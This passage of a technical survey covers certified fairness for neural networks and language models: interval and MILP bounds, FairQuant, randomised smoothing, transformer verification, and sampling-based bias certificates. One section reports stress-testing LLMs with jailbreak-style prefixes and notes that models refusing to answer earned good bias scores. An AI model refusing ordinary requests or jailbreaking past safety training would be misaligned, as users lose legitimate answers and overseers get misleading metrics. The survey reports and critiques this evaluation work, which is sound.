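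One encoding can serve several consumers. On the health data, the producer trained the encoder without five medical labels, and consumers then trained classifiers to predict those labels. Between 86% and 98% of people received certificates for these new tasks.

The arrangement depends on an honest producer. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that it fails if the producer ignores the similarity rule or deliberately learns a discriminatory encoding. FairProof, which also certifies one customer at a time, uses cryptography so customers don't have to trust the company's word.

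In *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (2022), Peychev and colleagues extended the approach to images with a method called LASSI. LASSI relies on randomised smoothing, so its guarantees are statistical. Wicker and colleagues consider such guarantees much weaker than those from MILP.

### The people in a distribution

Wicker and colleagues avoid MILP by fitting a box around the people who are similar to a given person and applying interval bound propagation (IBP) to the box. Their metric uses a matrix *S* that describes how far features may vary, separately and together, among similar people:

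$$d(x,x') = \sqrt{(x-x')^{\top} S^{-1} (x-x')}.$$

The people within distance *r* of *x* fill an ellipse, or its equivalent in more dimensions. Wicker and colleagues prove that this ellipse fits inside a box that extends *r*√*S*ᵢᵢ from *x* in each feature *i*.

The box can be much larger than the ellipse. Suppose two features usually rise and fall together, with *S*₁₁ = *S*₂₂ = 1 and *S*₁₂ = 0.9. For *r* = 0.1, the box extends 0.1 in each direction. Someone who is 0.09 higher in both features is at distance 0.092, so they are similar to the original person. Someone who is 0.09 higher in one feature and 0.09 lower in the other is at distance 0.40, so they are not similar, but they are still in the box. The share of the box that the ellipse fills shrinks very quickly as the number of features grows, so a fair network may fail certification because of people who are not similar to the original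 person.

A distributional guarantee requires the bound to hold even after the population shifts. In the simplest version, it covers any population that could be produced by moving the people in the data an average distance of at most γ. Because checking every possible move is too hard, Wicker and colleagues enlarge each person's radius by the distance that person might move, and look for the worst way to divide the total distance among people. For example, with two people and γ = 0.1, they might enlarge both radii by 0.1, or enlarge one by 0.2 and leave the other unchanged.

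They turned these calculations into three training methods, each of which adds a fairness term to the ordinary loss:

- **F-IBP** uses the proven upper bound on the violation around each person in the training data.
- **U-DIF** uses the proven upper bound over all nearby populations.
- **L-DIF** uses the worst violation that an attack can find over those populations, which is only a lower bound.

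The table compares them on predicting whether people in US census data have a job and whether they have health insurance. The networks had two hidden layers of 256 units, and gender was the protected attribute. Each bound is a proven limit on the average violation over nearby populations, with *r* = 0.05 and γ = 0.1.

| Training | Employment: accuracy | Employment: bound | Insurance: accuracy | Insurance: bound |
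|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without the gender column | 80.9% | 0.999 | 72.1% | 1.000 |
| SenSR | 74.3% | 0.639 | 70.9% | 0.899 |
| F-IBP | 74.3% | 0.178 | 69.9% | 0.288 |
| L-DIF | 73.8% | 0.091 | 69.8% | 0.136 |
| U-DIF | 72.4% | 0.067 | 68.1% | 0.071 |

On a third task, predicting income, U-DIF lowered the bound from 1.000 to 0.042 and accuracy from 82.0% to 72.5%. The bounds near 1 do not prove that ordinary training and SenSR produced unfair networks, since neither method used interval bounds in training.

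These bounds limit the average change in score, so a bound of 0.071 would still allow 7% of people to see their score change from 0 to 1. The bounds also carry sampling error, because Wicker and colleagues calculated them from 1,000 test people. By their formula, the figure for the whole population could differ by about 0.043 at 95% confidence, which is as large as the bound for income.

A bound on scores does not guarantee that similar people get the same label either. Suppose two similar people have scores of 0.9 and 0.1. Dividing every logit by 1,000 changes these scores to about 0.5005 and 0.4995. The violation, measured as the gap between the scores, falls from 0.8 to 0.001, but the two people still get opposite labels. The ordinary loss discourages scores so close to 0.5, but a large weight on fairness can override it.

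The published formulas also leave it unclear whether the box contains an attribute swap. The appendix takes *S* to be a matrix whose diagonal entries cannot exceed 1. Read literally, this means the box extends at most 0.05 from a person's value in any feature, which is too little to change a gender coded as 0 into a 1. SenSR's metric, by contrast, does not limit movement in the sensitive directions. Wicker and colleagues say they use that metric, so the printed formula may be an error.

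To test the bounds on real changes in population, they trained networks on data from California and applied them to other states. The lower bound was close to the worst average violation they observed. The upper bound was higher but still informative for networks trained with distributional guarantees. On a laptop, F-IBP trained networks with more than 4,000 hidden units in under five minutes, and L-DIF took less than an hour.

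Distributional training had mixed effects on group fairness. Wicker and colleagues measured gaps between men and women in the share of positive predictions, in true positive rates, and in the error rates used for equalized odds. On the insurance task, U-DIF widened the gap in positive predictions from 0.006 to 0.028, in true positive rates from 0.008 to 0.054, and in equalized odds error rates from 0.023 to 0.064. On the employment task, it narrowed all three gaps slightly. Wicker and colleagues conclude that distributional training improves group fairness more often than not, but on these three measures L-DIF and U-DIF did better than ordinary training in only 8 of 18 comparisons.

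### Every possible input

*Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (Benussi, Patane and colleagues, 2022) searches for the worst pair of similar people anywhere in the input space. The MILP solver varies both inputs and must measure the gap between their scores, whereas a robustness check fixes one input and needs only the sign of the logit. Benussi and colleagues therefore enclose the curve that turns logits into scores between two chains of straight line segments, which a linear solver can handle. With 32 points in each chain, the error is about 0.00001.

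The solver reports upper and lower limits on the answer as it runs, so stopping it early still gives a valid bound. Benussi and colleagues allowed 180 seconds per check for networks with one to four layers of 8 to 64 units, trained without the main sensitive features. For every network, the bound exceeded 0.5 once the allowed distance between similar people reached 0.25. A real change of more than 0.5 would always change the decision about a person, but the bound may overstate the real change.

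Training also used the solver. For each person in the training data, it found the similar person whose score differed most, and the loss penalised the difference. Training took about three hours on average for networks with up to two hidden layers and 64 units. For networks with more than one hidden layer, the certified violation was on average 27,739 times smaller than with SenSR and 78,598 times smaller than with ordinary training without the sensitive features. Balanced accuracy improved slightly.

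Such large factors suggest that the range of scores had shrunk. No violation can exceed 1, so at least one of these networks must have had a violation below 1/78,598, or about 0.000013, between people up to 0.2 apart. Fifty steps of 0.2 connect people at distance 10, so their scores would differ by less than 0.001. That network must have given people across a wide range almost the same score and separated them only by which side of 0.5 their scores fell on.

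A later experiment supports this suspicion. *Correct-By-Construction* reports that after Benussi's training, swapping a protected attribute still changed the label for 0.8% to 16.5% of people in the test set, depending on the dataset and attribute.

Yeom and Fredrikson prove a global guarantee without analysing the network at all. Their smoothed classifier adds random noise *z* to the input and averages the original classifier's labels. The noise has a density proportional to e^(−2*d*(0, *z*)), which makes changes that are large by the fair metric rare. The proof compares two people at distance *d*:

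1. Moving from one person to the other multiplies the probability of any noisy input by at most *c* = e^(2*d*), and divides it by at most the same factor.
2. The two people's chances of any label can then differ by at most (*c* − 1)/(*c* + 1).
3. That fraction never exceeds *d*, so the smoothed classifier satisfies Dwork's condition for every pair of people.

For *d* = 0.1, *c* is about 1.22 and the chances can differ by at most 0.0997. This limit doesn't depend on the network's size or how unfair it was originally. Yeom and Fredrikson report that networks smoothed with a similar method, using Gaussian noise, were often about as accurate as the originals on four datasets.

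The recipe fails if the metric gives a feature a weight of exactly zero, as it should for a protected attribute under the swap definition. The noise would then have to spread evenly over an infinite range, which no probability distribution can do. For an attribute with a few possible values, a developer could average over those values instead.

Kim and colleagues use the swap definition and calculate how much of the input space satisfies it. Their tool, FairQuant, divides the space into pieces:

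1. For each piece, it computes one interval for the network's output on men and another for its output on women.
2. If both intervals lie on the same side of the threshold, every pair in the piece is fair. If they lie on opposite sides, every pair is unfair.
3. Otherwise, it cuts the piece in half along the feature that most affects the output and tries again.

FairQuant's hiring example has 30 pairs of applicants, and the first attempt to certify the whole space is inconclusive. Splitting the space by interview score separates the 12 pairs with scores of 4 or 5. Their output lies between 1.49 and 2.65 for women and between 1.0 and 2.36 for men, so the network accepts them all and FairQuant certifies 40% of the space. After another split, FairQuant also certifies the 6 pairs with a score of 3.

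After 15 cuts, FairQuant also tests up to ten random people in a piece. If it finds a discriminatory sample, it leaves the piece undecided. It stops analyzing any piece after 20 cuts. Kim and colleagues applied it to 32 networks.

| Dataset | Features | Largest network | Certified share of input space | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 16 | 300 units | 83.7% to 96.4% | 71 seconds |
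| German credit | 20 | 124 units | 32.7% to 99.8% | 32 seconds |
| Adult | 13 | 200 units | 19.1% to 91.1% | 8 minutes |
| COMPAS | 6 | 10,000 units | 97.3% to 98.2% | 101 seconds |

FairQuant found discriminatory samples in all 32 networks, so none was globally fair. Fairify, an earlier verifier, found them in only 20, although it usually ran for about half an hour. The network with 10,000 units was probably easier to analyse because it had only six features. Much smaller networks on the Adult dataset had the lowest certified shares.

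These percentages treat every combination of features as equally likely, but real people may be concentrated in the undecided combinations. The credit dataset allows more than 435 trillion possible records, so even a certified share of 99.8% leaves over 800 billion undecided. A network that gives almost everyone the same label is easy to certify, and the two credit networks with the highest certified shares were the least accurate of the five.

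### Training that starts from a fair network

*Correct-By-Construction* aims to produce a network that is globally fair by the swap definition without verifying it after training. It begins with a network whose weights are all close to zero. Fairify verified such networks for six datasets in 2 to 38 minutes each. They probably passed because they gave nearly everyone the same label.

Training then uses randomised response, a technique that survey researchers developed to protect people who answer sensitive questions. Each time it uses a record, the algorithm keeps the true protected attribute with probability

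$$p = \frac{e^{\gamma}}{e^{\gamma} + k - 1}$$

and otherwise replaces it with another of the *k* possible values. With two values, γ = 0 amounts to tossing a coin, while γ = 1 keeps the true value 73% of the time. The paper chooses γ so that the effects of different attribute values on each parameter cancel out on average, and concludes that a fair network stays fair after every update.

The proof doesn't support this conclusion, because the effects cancel only on average and the argument treats each update as infinitely small. In a minimal network with the logit θ*a*, where the protected attribute *a* is −1 or 1, both groups get a logit of 0 at θ = 0, so the network is fair. The two values of *a* push θ in opposite directions, and choosing *a* by coin toss makes these pushes cancel on average. But in a batch of 64 people, the size used in the experiments, the pushes cancel exactly only about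 one time in ten. Otherwise θ moves away from 0, and the two groups get logits with opposite signs. Larger batches make the error smaller but do not remove it.

The experiments verified only the starting networks. After training, swapping the protected attribute changed no predicted labels in the test data, in any of nine combinations of dataset and attribute. This is good evidence that the method works well in practice, but augmented training can provide the same kind of evidence. The method also closely resembles augmented training, since it pairs randomly altered attributes with the original labels.

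A stronger test was feasible. The trained networks had five hidden layers with 124 units in total. In a network of that size trained on Adult, FairQuant found more than 25,000 discriminatory samples in about four minutes.

On the census data, 100 training passes with the method took 122 seconds, 2% longer than ordinary training, while Ruoss's method took 497 seconds. Accuracy was 83.2%, compared with 83.3% for ordinary training, but on COMPAS accuracy fell from 72.5% to 67.8%. The experiments also included a network with 8.4 million parameters. They did not include an ordinary network without the protected column, although such a network always satisfies the swap definition.

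Some of the comparisons with Ruoss's method look wrong. For Law School, the paper lists 25.6% of people as treated fairly after ordinary training and 51.1% after Ruoss's training. Ruoss and colleagues published the same figures as the shares of people they could certify. If the paper's numbers come from there, the comparison counts everyone without a certificate as treated unfairly. That would include the 2,191 people the paper reports as still treated unfairly after Ruoss's training.

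#### Who sought guarantees during training

*Correct-By-Construction* describes the work of Ruoss and colleagues as "the only approach that aims to provide individual fairness guarantees during training". Two of its baselines contradict this. Benussi and colleagues used a solver to find the worst-case similar person for every training example. Wicker and colleagues put a proven upper bound into the loss, which is certified training in the strict sense. Ruoss and colleagues themselves trained on counterexamples found by a search and calculated their certificates afterwards.

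The paper is more convincing when it says that these guarantees differ in kind from the one it seeks. Benussi's and Wicker's training methods do not guarantee that labels stay the same across the whole input space. Ruoss's does not either, because each of its certificates covers only one person.

### Repairing a trained network

Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, begin with a network that already discriminates and a repair set, a list of people it treats unfairly. They need only a small part of the original training data, so someone who obtained the network from another company could use the method. It has two stages:

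1. IBP puts a box around the values that can reach the last layer for anyone similar to a person in the repair set. Training adjusts the earlier layers to shrink these boxes.
2. An MILP solver looks for the smallest change to the last layer that provably keeps all outputs for each person and those similar to them on one side of the threshold.

The second stage uses tighter bounds than IBP, because loose bounds would force unnecessary changes to the weights. In one example, the output is 1 − 0.1*h*₁ − 0.1*h*₂, and each hidden value can reach 14. IBP allows for both values reaching 14 at once, which would give an output of −1.8. To rule out negative outputs, the solver would have to cut both weights from 0.1 to 0.036. But the two values never add up to more than 16, so weights of 0.0625 would be enough. Ma and colleagues bound each hidden value by a formula in the inputs, which limits the sum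 to 19.6 and allows weights of 0.051.

If the solver finds a solution, the proof covers everyone in the repair set and everyone similar to them, but nobody else. In wider tests by Ma and colleagues, the repair reduced unfairness by an average of 95.9% on the full datasets and 93.2% over the whole input space, compared with 71.4% and 72.7% for the best alternative. The proof does not guarantee these reductions. If a network originally discriminated on 10% of possible records, after a 93.2% reduction it would still discriminate on about 0.7%.

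### Which certificates can reveal a proxy

A proxy is an unprotected feature that carries information about a protected one, such as a postcode in a segregated city. A certificate can expose a network's reliance on a proxy only if the perturbation set lets the proxy change.

FairQuant and *Correct-By-Construction* keep every unprotected feature fixed, so a lender that decides by postcode alone would pass for every customer, whatever the racial make-up of each area. FairProof and the looser of Ma's two definitions of similarity let unprotected features change slightly, but this would fail such a lender only for customers close to the boundary between approval and refusal.

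With Ruoss's method, the answer depends on the regulator, who could write a rule that lets the postcode change freely. One rule that Ruoss and colleagues tested compares people by quantiles, meaning their rank on certain attributes, to counter disadvantages between social groups. In the earlier example, where a financial rating includes a two-point bonus for one group, matching people by rank within their own group would pair an applicant rated 3 with one rated 1 in the other group. If reliability has the same distribution in both groups, the second applicant is the first one's counterfactual twin. Under the quantile rule, the method certified 76.9% of people in the Law School dataset, compared with 56.5% for an ordinary encoder.

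The metrics that Benussi and Wicker take from SenSR detect proxies automatically. A simple model predicts the protected attribute from the other features, and differences that help the prediction add little or nothing to the distance between people. If postcodes predict race, two people who differ only in postcode count as similar. This let Benussi and colleagues find large violations in networks that had never received the main sensitive features.

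Such a metric can also ignore relevant differences between people. If the financial rating is the only feature that predicts the group, the metric treats all ratings as alike, and a lender that uses ratings to judge reliability will fail. The metric can also miss proxies, because a linear model may not detect two features that reveal gender only in combination.

Yeom and Fredrikson derive a metric from the model itself. It is the tightest metric under which the model is fair, and it shows how much the model relies on each feature. They prove that, for a linear model, the metric weights each feature by the size of its coefficient. If a lender's score is 0.3 times income plus 0.2 times a postcode index, the weights are 0.3 for income, 0.2 for postcode and 0 for race. Anyone can see from these weights that the lender uses postcodes, but they need to know the city to recognise that postcodes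 stand in for race.

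## Guarantees for transformers and large language models

The largest network Kim and colleagues checked for individual fairness had 10,000 units. Modern language models are transformers with millions or billions of parameters, and many generate text instead of choosing a label. Proven worst-case bounds for such models are still too loose to be useful, so researchers have developed weaker guarantees based on sampling.

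Checking every text in a small perturbation set still works for a transformer of any size, provided the model always gives the same label to the same text. Sets too large to check exhaustively need a bound instead.

### Why interval bounds fail in deep transformers

In a step called attention, each layer of a transformer computes a query, a key and a value for every word, each of which is a list of numbers. The layer scores how much one word should draw on another by multiplying the first word's query by the second word's key, coordinate by coordinate, and adding up the products. Softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to 1, which the layer uses to average the values.

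Interval bound propagation (IBP) can give loose bounds on attention scores because it bounds the query and key separately, even when both depend on the same word. Suppose a word attends to itself, with query *x* and key 2 − *x*, where *x* is between 0 and 2. The score *x*(2 − *x*) is at most 1, but IBP gives an upper bound of 4 because it allows each factor to be anything from 0 to 2. Softmax then raises *e* to the power of the score, so the bound becomes about 55, while the true maximum is about 2.7. In GPT-2, an early language model, each score is the sum of 64 such products.

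The network then multiplies the shares by the values, which can also vary, and passes the result to the next layer. Multiplying two intervals that run from 0.9 to 1.1 gives an interval from 0.81 to 1.21. If each later round multiplies two intervals equal to the previous result, the range widens to 0.19 to 4.59 by the fourth round.

In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how quickly the bounds deteriorate. They trained small transformers to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative, then calculated how far one word's embedding could move while the label provably stayed the same. They compared IBP with linear bounds, which keep each hidden value between two linear functions of the input instead of two fixed numbers. The last column gives the distance to the nearest word that actually changed the label.

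| Layers | Certified distance, IBP | Certified distance, linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.48 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.0000002 | 0.15 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.07 | 1.1 |

Adding a second layer cut IBP's certified distance by a factor of about 1,400, and adding a third cut it by a further factor of about 300, although the networks themselves were no more fragile. With linear bounds, the certified distance shrank by a factor of two or three per layer. Shi and colleagues did not attempt to verify BERT, which they considered too hard to verify tightly. They also simplified a normalisation step in their own networks to keep the bounds tight.

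Those networks were trained in the ordinary way, and training with IBP can narrow the intervals. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) tried IBP on BERT in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, but reported the result as "N.A." because the intervals grew exponentially with depth and became too loose to use.

They worked around the problem by keeping the intervals out of BERT. A small convolutional network first turns the text into a vector, and IBP limits how far any permitted word substitution can move that vector. BERT then classifies many copies of the vector with random noise added. If a share *p* of the noisy copies gets the leading label, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the smoothed classifier keeps that label for every vector within a distance of

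$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 1, a share of 84% gives a distance of about 1, and 98% gives about 2. The text gets a certificate if *R* is at least as large as IBP's limit.

Zhao's method certified 90.6% of Yelp reviews and 76.5% of film reviews as correctly classified. In the same test, Jia's convolutional network with IBP reached 83.8% and 68.6%, and SAFER, which randomises the words themselves, reached 80.6% and 69.2%. Each of Zhao's certificates required about 30,000 noisy copies and holds with 99.9% confidence.

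### Tighter bounds for attention

In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) improve the linear bounds of Shi and colleagues on attention's products. If a query *q* and a key *k* both lie between 0 and 2, Shi's upper bound on their product is 2*q*. In the example above, this can reach 4, which is no better than IBP. But 2*k* is also a valid upper bound, and so is any weighted average of the two. Their equal average, *q* + *k*, is always 2 in the example because *k* = 2 − *q*. This halves the upper bound, although the true maximum is 1.

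One version of Liu's method searches for the best weights. In 1,400 checks on ten models, including a compressed version of BERT, the new bounds were tighter than Shi's in most cases but took longer to compute. Liu and colleagues nevertheless say transformer verification is at "a very early stage".

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) shows that part of the difficulty is unavoidable. Each attention head in a transformer layer computes attention separately. If the query and keys can vary anywhere within boxes, finding the exact worst case for a single head is NP-hard, even with two words, which means that no known method solves all such problems quickly. The problem becomes tractable when the query is fixed, so softmax is not the source of the hardness.

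It is also tractable when the words come from a list, as they do in attribute swaps. Suppose the query is fixed and we want to know whether one number in the head's output can reach *r*. Write *s*ⱼ for the score of word *j* and *h*ⱼ for its contribution to that number. Since the output is a weighted average, it reaches *r* exactly when

$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j - r) \ge 0.$$

Each slot affects only its own term, so we can choose the best word for each slot separately. With three slots and 160 names, each value of *r* requires 480 calculations instead of 4.1 million. If the query word can change too, we repeat the procedure for each of its options.

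This shortcut stops working after the first layer, because by then each word's representation depends on all the others. Ataei's more general bounds, for words that can move within continuous regions, were tighter than linear bounds on every head of the smallest GPT-2, typically by a factor of four to twenty. But they cover one head at a time, and simply adding them up does not give a useful certificate for the whole model.

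Other researchers carry more flexible shapes than boxes through the layers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes rules for doing this in models the size of GPT-2 and a very small BERT. It also proves that normalisation stops the bounds from growing without limit, because this step rescales each list of numbers to a fixed overall size. In GPT-2, where the lists have 768 numbers, no normalised number can exceed about 27.7 in size before the network applies its learned scaling. However, typical values are around 1. The limit also holds for every possible text, so a bound that reaches it gives no information about the particular comment.

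Some certified networks avoid these calculations by limiting how fast the output can change. Standard attention has no such limit, because doubling the input values quadruples the attention scores. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of this approach, identifies no transformer with certificates as strong as those for convolutional networks.

### When the answer is free text

A certificate for a classifier can require the label to stay the same, but a free-text answer has no label. Two answers may differ only in a pronoun, or they may read equally well but give different advice.

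Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, define the requirement in terms of content. Let *H(Y)* stand for the conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone of an answer *Y*. For two prompts *x* and *x′* that differ only in the group they mention, the model should satisfy

$$p(H(Y)=h \mid x) \approx p(H(Y)=h \mid x') \quad \text{for every possible content } h.$$

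The definition compares probabilities because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. However, no general procedure can compute *H*, and a certificate would need one.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) treats the random draws used to generate tokens as background factors in a causal model, like those in Kusner's definition. A tester can change the prompt and reuse the same draws, so chance alone does not make the answers differ.

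Someone must still judge whether a difference is unfair, and people disagree about this. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025), graders compared answers about patients who differed in identity. They found bias at an overall rate of 26%, but the rate differed significantly between graders.

Some prompts also deserve different answers, like the asymmetric counterfactuals in toxicity classification. For example, medical advice may depend on a patient's sex. Demir and colleagues built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ in race or gender and labelled each pair by whether the difference matters to the task.

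They then studied reinforcement learning, which trains a model to give answers that a second model, the reward model, scores highly. Standard training improved the answers overall but widened the gaps in quality between groups. The reward model was itself biased, scoring the same answer higher when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man.

To avoid this bias, one of their methods compares answers under the same prompt. It takes the answers written for a man, changes the gendered words to refer to a woman, and scores them alongside the answers written for a woman. Training then reduces the difference between the average scores, and the method repeats the process with the genders reversed. Demir and colleagues report smaller differences between groups without a loss of quality.

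This method resembles logit pairing and likewise provides no certificate. Equal scores don't guarantee equal content. A model might advise men to see a specialist and women to rest, and the measured gap would be zero if the reward model rated both answers equally.

### Confidence intervals instead of proofs

In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that a language model will always produce some biased answers, so they ask how often it does so instead of seeking a worst-case guarantee. Existing verifiers need access to a model's parameters, which companies often keep secret, and their bounds become too loose for large models. *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the work, also rejects randomised smoothing, because smoothing certifies only the smoothed model and requires orders of magnitude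 more computation for each answer.

Their method, LLMCert-B, estimates a rate by sampling:

1. Take a set of prompts that differ only in the group they mention.
2. Draw a random piece of text from a stated distribution and put it in front of every prompt in the set.
3. Collect the model's answers, and use an automatic detector to decide whether they show bias.
4. Repeat this 50 times, and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the probability of unbiased answers.

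Suppose the detector finds no bias in any of the 50 samples. The upper limit on the rate of biased answers is the rate *p* at which such a clean result would have a probability of only 2.5%. (A two-sided interval divides its 5% error equally between the two ends.) So

$$(1-p)^{50} = 0.025, \qquad p = 1 - 0.025^{1/50} \approx 0.071.$$

A perfect result on 50 samples certifies only that at most 7.1% of answers are biased. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 370 samples with no biased answers, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,700. It can reach zero only if the samples cover every case.

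Unlike a worst-case proof, which leaves no exceptions within its perturbation set, the statistical certificate allows up to 7.1% of samples to produce biased answers, and it does not identify which ones. It also applies only to the distribution the tester chose, so it does not cover someone who deliberately searches for a damaging prompt. The interval can also miss the true rate. On one dataset, Chaudhary and colleagues calculated 250 intervals for each model and each kind of added text. At 95% confidence, up to about 12 of every 250 could be expected to miss.

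The choice of distribution had a large effect on the results. The table shows some average intervals for the rate of unbiased answers to prompts about men and women in various occupations. The added text was either a random string or a variation on known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training.

| Model | Unbiased with no added text | Random text | Variations on jailbreaks |
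|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 92% to 100% | 22% to 42% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 92% to 100% | 80% to 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 93% to 100% | 92% to 100% |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. But the figures show that the same model can receive a nearly perfect certificate or a very poor one, depending on what the tester samples.

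A model can also get a good certificate by refusing to answer, just as a lender that rejects every applicant passes the swap test. Chaudhary and colleagues found that several models, including Claude, often refused and that the detector counted these refusals as unbiased.

The certificate also depends on the detector, which agreed with human judgements in 76% of cases on the occupation prompts. The confidence interval covers the rate at which the detector flags answers as biased, which can differ from the rate people would see. If a detector missed half of all biased answers, a limit of 7.1% on flagged answers would allow a true rate of up to 14.2%.

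### What COFT guarantees

LLMCert-B tests a model without changing it. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *COFT*, change how a model chooses each token as it writes, without retraining it. At each step, their method does the following:

1. It runs the model on the original prompt and on a masked copy, in which neutral markers replace the identity words. Both runs include everything the model has written so far.
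2. It blends the two sets of logits, giving weight λ to the masked run.
3. It keeps only the tokens whose probability reaches a threshold in both the blended and the masked results.
4. It draws the next token from those that remain.

Suppose a prompt about a woman makes "nurse" three times as likely as "doctor", while the masked prompt makes them equally likely. With λ = 0.6, the blend makes "nurse" 3^0.4, or about 1.55, times as likely. If a prompt about a man makes "doctor" three times as likely as "nurse", the blend reduces that ratio to about 1.55 too. The bias is smaller, but the two prompts still give different results. Setting λ to 1 would remove the difference whenever the masked prompts are identical, which amounts to Garg's blindness.

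The guarantee concerns the filter in the third step. Fayyazi and colleagues set its threshold with conformal prediction, using texts in which the next token is known. For each of these tokens, they take the smaller of its two probabilities, and they choose a threshold that about 90% of the tokens pass. Write *v*\* for the true next token in a new text and *C* for the set of tokens that pass the filter. The theorem is then

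$$\Pr(v^* \in C) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

with α = 0.10 in their main experiments. In other words, the filter keeps the true next token at least 90% of the time. This holds for a single step and on average over texts, not for each particular prompt. It also requires the new texts to be exchangeable with the ones used to set the threshold, which roughly means that they come from the same source.

This guarantee is much weaker than a proof of fair answers. The theorem limits how often the filter removes the true token, but not how often it lets a biased one through. A filter that kept the whole vocabulary would satisfy the bound and remove no bias. The theorem also defines the true token as whatever came next in a text, even if the text repeats a stereotype.

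The guarantee also does not cover a complete answer. If each step can fail 10% of the time, the simplest bound on the chance of any failure reaches 100% after ten steps. This bound would require a failure rate of about 0.04% per step to guarantee 90% over an answer of 256 tokens, the maximum length in the experiments. Fayyazi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and two others. When no token passes the filter, the model falls back on the most likely token in the blend, and the guarantee does not cover that choice. The method also cannot control unmasked clues to identity.

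In practice, COFT reduced measured bias. With LLaMA-2-13B, the rate of biased decisions on BBQ, a question-answering test, fell from 27% to 14%, compared with 19% for the best alternative in the main comparison. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell only slightly, from 47.9% to 47.5%, and the model generated text about 10% more slowly. Blending seems to have contributed more than the certified filter. The average bias score over six datasets was 0.149 with blending alone, 0.171 with the filter alone and 0.129 with both.

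### What a prompt swap measures

Both statistical certificates and ordinary bias tests compare answers before and after a change to the prompt. But language models often give different answers after changes that should not matter. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.9% of the answers changed. When they instead reworded one sentence without changing its meaning, 14.1% changed. The difference, about seven questions, is not statistically significant.

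Yang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing every swap with a baseline, preferably a paraphrase that changes about the same number of tokens. When they applied this comparison to an earlier study that had found medical models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. With an uncorrected threshold of 5%, chance alone would produce about six significant results.

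The baseline helps identify why the answers change, and therefore how to fix the model. A model that is unstable under any rewording needs to become more stable in general, and training it only on gender swaps may leave most of the problem in place. A diagnosis that depends on the word "female" is still unfair, and the patient is still a discriminatory sample under the swap definition, even if a paraphrase would have changed the diagnosis too.

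Tests can still detect real bias despite this instability. Yang and colleagues found a clear gender bias when they tested how models infer occupations from biographies. General instability tends to shift answers in both directions, so a consistent shift in one direction, even a small one, is evidence of bias. Measuring probabilities also helps, because a count of changed answers would miss a fall in an answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.85.

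The wording of a test can also create misleading differences between groups. In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) filled sentence templates with the names of racial groups and asked models to classify the sentiment. The models misclassified positive and neutral sentences as negative more often when the sentences were about white people than when they were about other groups. Taken at face value, this would mean that the models are biased against white people.

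Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest another explanation. American texts often mention race when a person is not white and leave it out when the person is, so "White president" is a more unusual phrase than "Black president", and the unfamiliar wording may cause the errors. They have not proved this, but the same pattern appeared across several model families and three sets of templates. If they are right, changing one word in a prompt can also change how natural it sounds, and a swap test measures this effect together with the effect of race. Comparing "Black president" with "president" alone would be closer to how people write, but it would no longer swap one named group for another.
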